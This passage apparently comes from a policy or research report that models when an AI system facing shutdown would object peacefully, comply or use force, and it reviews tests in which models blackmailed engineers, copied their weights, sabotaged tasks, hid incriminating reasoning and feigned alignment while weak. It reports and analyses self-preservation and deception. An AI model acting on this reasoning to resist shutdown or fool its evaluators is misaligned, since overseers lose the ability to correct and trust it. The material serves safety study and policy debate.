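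None of this would restrain a system that was confident of winning by force. Even if outsiders saw every act of suppression and suppression always backfired, a peaceful challenge would be worth 0.86 with the other numbers at their original values. A system that gave itself a 90 per cent chance of victory would still do better by attacking.

The fear of backfire can also help a system, because an authority that expects backfire may hold back, as some rulers seem to. If that fear cut the chance of suppression from 60 to 42 per cent, it would raise the value of a challenge from 0.44 to 0.503, even if no suppression ever backfired. That gain of 0.063 is as much as backfire itself added in the original example.

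The model leaves out the damage done by fighting. If a war destroyed a fifth of what was at stake, as in the example from Goldstein's work, victory would be worth only 0.8, and violence would need a success rate of about 63 per cent to beat a peaceful challenge worth 0.503. The model also leaves out the possibility that a system would be unwilling to hurt people whatever it stood to gain. It omits time too, which could matter just as much. East Timor waited almost eight years after the Dili massacre for its vote, and a system that has to act by this evening may give no weight to public opinion eight years later.

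An open challenge also warns people. If the challenge fails, the system may have less chance of succeeding by force later, because its operators will be watching it. This gives a peaceful system a reason to be open and a hostile one a reason to stay quiet.

### What models did when they faced replacement

Developers have tested AI models in fictional versions of this situation. Anthropic described one such test in the system card, or test report, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model acted as an assistant at an invented company, and the emails it could read implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It made this threat in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said its successor was more capable and shared its values.

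The testers had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to key decision-makers. In a few tests it also made unauthorised copies of its weights. It generally did this when it was about to be retrained in a clearly harmful way that went against its values, and an outside service seemed ready to receive the copy safely. These cases resemble the bottom row of the table, because complying would itself have erased the model's goals, but they were rare and the scenarios were far-fetched.

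Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* extended the blackmail test to 16 models from several developers. The models handled a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, the company was about to replace the model and had abandoned the goal it had given the model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4o did so in 15 per cent. Across the experiments, either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals could be enough to produce harmful behaviour, and no model misbehaved when neither was present.

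To make blackmail seem necessary, the experimenters implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that the executive's likely successors agreed with him. In the payoff model, this brought the chance of a successful appeal close to zero, and there was no public to be outraged. If complying was also worth nothing to the AI, even a 1 per cent chance of success by harmful means would have been better than its other options. The results are at least consistent with this, since the AI models preferred ethical means when these were available and often did harm when they were not.

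Blackmail isn't violence, though, because it threatens a reputation rather than a body. Like lying and secret copying, it falls between open protest and physical attack. The tests are therefore better evidence of when a model abandons open methods than of when it would hurt someone. Anthropic did build a more artificial scenario in which a model could take lethal action, and Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* describes models attempting murder in such simulations. Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved in any of these ways.

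Newer Claude models do much better. The Next Web (2026) reports that every one since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a blackmail rate of zero on the test. That is less reassuring for Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained both on similar scenarios, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's researchers got better results by training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas.

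Anthropic now routinely checks its models for self-preservation. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, lists self-preservation among several dozen traits scored in about 4,100 simulated investigations. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model and found that, in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, the model got around a restriction to finish a user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own.

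The same system card contains something closer to an open objection. In interviews, the model often pointed out that it might describe its situation positively only because Anthropic had trained it to. It refused consent most consistently for training that shapes such self-reports. Going ahead with that training anyway would count as suppression as defined in this report, although a refusal that the interviewer invited is a very mild challenge.

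### Whether a model weighs its options at all

A model's written reasoning can resemble a comparison of payoffs. In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five options, with their advantages and disadvantages, seven minutes before its shutdown. It judged that doing nothing would fail its mission of promoting American industry, and that asking the executive for a discussion would be professional but would probably fail and take too long. It chose blackmail, which it judged might prevent the shutdown but could backfire and would leave evidence.

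Kutasov and colleagues suggest a less strategic explanation. They think Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats and gave it little guidance on acting independently, so the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it had learned to expect of an AI in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the name changes none of the payoffs. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles, along with stories of well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

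Google's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports signs of both explanations. In one scenario, a model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the rate of sabotage from 6.2 to 0.2 per cent. A system that compared payoffs would also sabotage less when it had less to lose. But the rate fell further when the researchers removed phrases that called the model "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment". Those phrases have little to do with the stakes and sound like the start of a science fiction story.

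Claude Sonnet 3.6 also gave different impressions of how it felt about being replaced. It used blackmail in 87 per cent of runs in the main version of the 16-model experiment. Yet when Anthropic interviewed it before its real retirement, it was generally neutral, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. It asked the company to standardise such interviews and to support users who had come to value a particular model. Either response might have been a performance that suited the setting.

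If models mostly act out roles, changing what they can expect to gain from protest will have little effect, and developers would do better to change the roles. Future systems may be more calculating. LawAI, a research institute, warns that as AIs get better at pursuing goals strategically, they will by default use the full range of strategies that might succeed, including criminal ones. On that view, the payoff model fits today's systems poorly but will become more accurate as AIs grow more strategic.

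### When peaceful conduct is a pretence

A system could also behave peacefully only because it is still weak. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of winning by force now and expects a 60 per cent chance in two years. With the original numbers, it would protest or comply today and attack later, and until then it would look like a system that would never attack.

This limits what anyone can learn from good behaviour. If half of all systems are sincere and half are pretending, and both kinds behave well while they are weak, a year of good behaviour would leave those odds unchanged. A test that seems to offer a real chance of winning by force would be more informative, but only if the system believed the chance was real. If pretenders saw through the test 80 per cent of the time and failed it otherwise, a pass would raise the chance that a system was sincere only from 50 to about 56 per cent.

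Models often suspect that they are being tested. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess whether its situation was real before acting, it misbehaved less when it said it was in a test. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, one critic of the model's safety evidence cannot rule out that it is only pretending to share OpenAI's aims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as updated in September 2026, warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. People therefore have no dependable way to tell whether Astra is pretending.

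Goldstein explains why such doubts could lead to violence even if the system is sincere. A power that expects a rival to overtake it may attack while it still can. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. Humans might suppress a peaceful AI for the same reason, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to act first. The danger is greatest when the balance of power shifts suddenly, because a gradual shift gives the two sides more chance to adjust their bargain.

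Human movements also adopt peaceful methods for tactical reasons, and Sharp's theory does not require protesters to be pacifists. But few protest movements can expect to become stronger than the army within a few years. Bystanders who think an AI could do so would have good reason to care whether its commitment to peace is sincere, and they would be slower to take its side if they doubted it. The probability *b* would then be low for both sincere systems and pretenders.

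### Persuasion in place of sympathy

Repression is supposed to backfire because people see an injustice, but a very persuasive AI system might produce the same reaction without one. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added two risks to its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). One is that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down or modifying it. The other is that a model could become so persuasive that it changes its users' beliefs. A model that did both could avoid shutdown by persuading people to defend it.

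If persuasion raised the chance of backfire from 30 to 90 per cent in the original example, a peaceful challenge would be worth about 0.63, much more than complying. The system would not have physically harmed anyone, but public anger would no longer indicate whether the system deserved support. Its developer would also have a strong reason to silence it before it could reach an audience.

It is unclear how close current models are to this. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Fooling simulated people may be much easier or much harder than persuading real people to campaign for an AI system.

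### What each side would have people do

People who want AI systems to rely on peaceful methods can argue for giving them a safe way to object. Suppose a developer's promise to hear objections cut the chance of suppression from 60 to 20 per cent. A peaceful challenge would be worth 0.58 even without backfire, compared with 0.44 before. A dependable channel would therefore raise the value of peaceful methods more than backfire did in the original example, without requiring a scandal.

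The same change makes objecting better than complying. Suleyman predicts that models will object more if they learn that they are allowed to, and he would then be right. Whether that is a problem depends on what the models would otherwise have done. But if objections made through the channel never changed any decision (*a* = 0), a challenge would be worth 0.46 without backfire, and complying would again be the better choice.

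Anthropic has built a limited channel of this kind. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, to interview models when it retires them, and to record their preferences, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. One reason it gave was safety, because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full use of the process, in January 2026. Besides giving Opus 3 its blog, Anthropic kept the model available to paying users. Opus 3 said it was at peace with its retirement.

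Anthropic admits that a model's answers may depend on the context and on how much it trusts the company. That trust may be hard to win, because developers test models by falsely telling them they are about to be replaced, then publish the results, which later models can read. A system that has learned about these tests could reasonably wonder whether an offer to hear its objections is another test.

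Keeping the weights is more controversial. In the payoff model it should raise *f*, and perhaps *s*, because a stored system might run again. Haggstrom nevertheless questions whether it would prevent models from resisting shutdown. *Model weight preservation* describes the policy as a good precedent that probably does little directly. One difficulty is that a stored copy has value only to a system that cares about its own survival. A system whose goal is to promote American industry achieves nothing while it is in storage. Also, in Anthropic's tests, a conflict over goals could lead to harmful behaviour even without any threat of replacement.

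People who fear that sympathy will protect dangerous systems would instead want shutdown to be routine, following published rules that no plea can override. This could weaken sympathy for the system, much as permit rules weaken sympathy for Russian protesters. If neither appeals nor backfire ever succeeded, a peaceful challenge would be worth only 0.38 with the original numbers, and a system that could get 0.5 by complying would comply.

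But routine shutdown is riskier with a cornered system. If complying and being suppressed are both worth nothing to it and no appeal can succeed, any chance of winning by force is better. Developers who choose this policy would have to train systems not to mind being shut down, or make security so strong that force is almost hopeless. The second option is less controversial, since a low *w* is useful whatever one thinks about objections. Goldstein would go further and cap increases in AI capabilities, which would also give humans less reason to attack a peaceful system before it became stronger.

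Both sides could also support making compliance more attractive. In the original example, raising the value of complying from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the value of a peaceful challenge only to about 0.53, so the system has less reason to challenge humans by any means. The success rate that violence must exceed also rises, to 60 per cent. A developer might make compliance more attractive by letting a system finish a project before retiring it, or by explaining a decision to it in advance. Mythos 5.1's priorities were similarly modest. It most often asked to be informed, for example when it had made a harmful mistake, and to be consulted about versions of itself without safeguards.

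Any such arrangement needs a clear line between objecting and attacking. Goldstein shows why with a simple game in which two sides at war can each fight a limited war or a total one. If both hold back, each gets 0.4, and if neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice for either side only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies have often relied on boundaries that both recognise, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. Humans and AIs share few such boundaries. A developer could try to create one by stating in advance which acts it will treat as legitimate objections, such as refusing a task or appealing to a named person, and which as attacks, such as secretly copying weights. A system that crossed the line could then expect a different response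 from one that had only objected.
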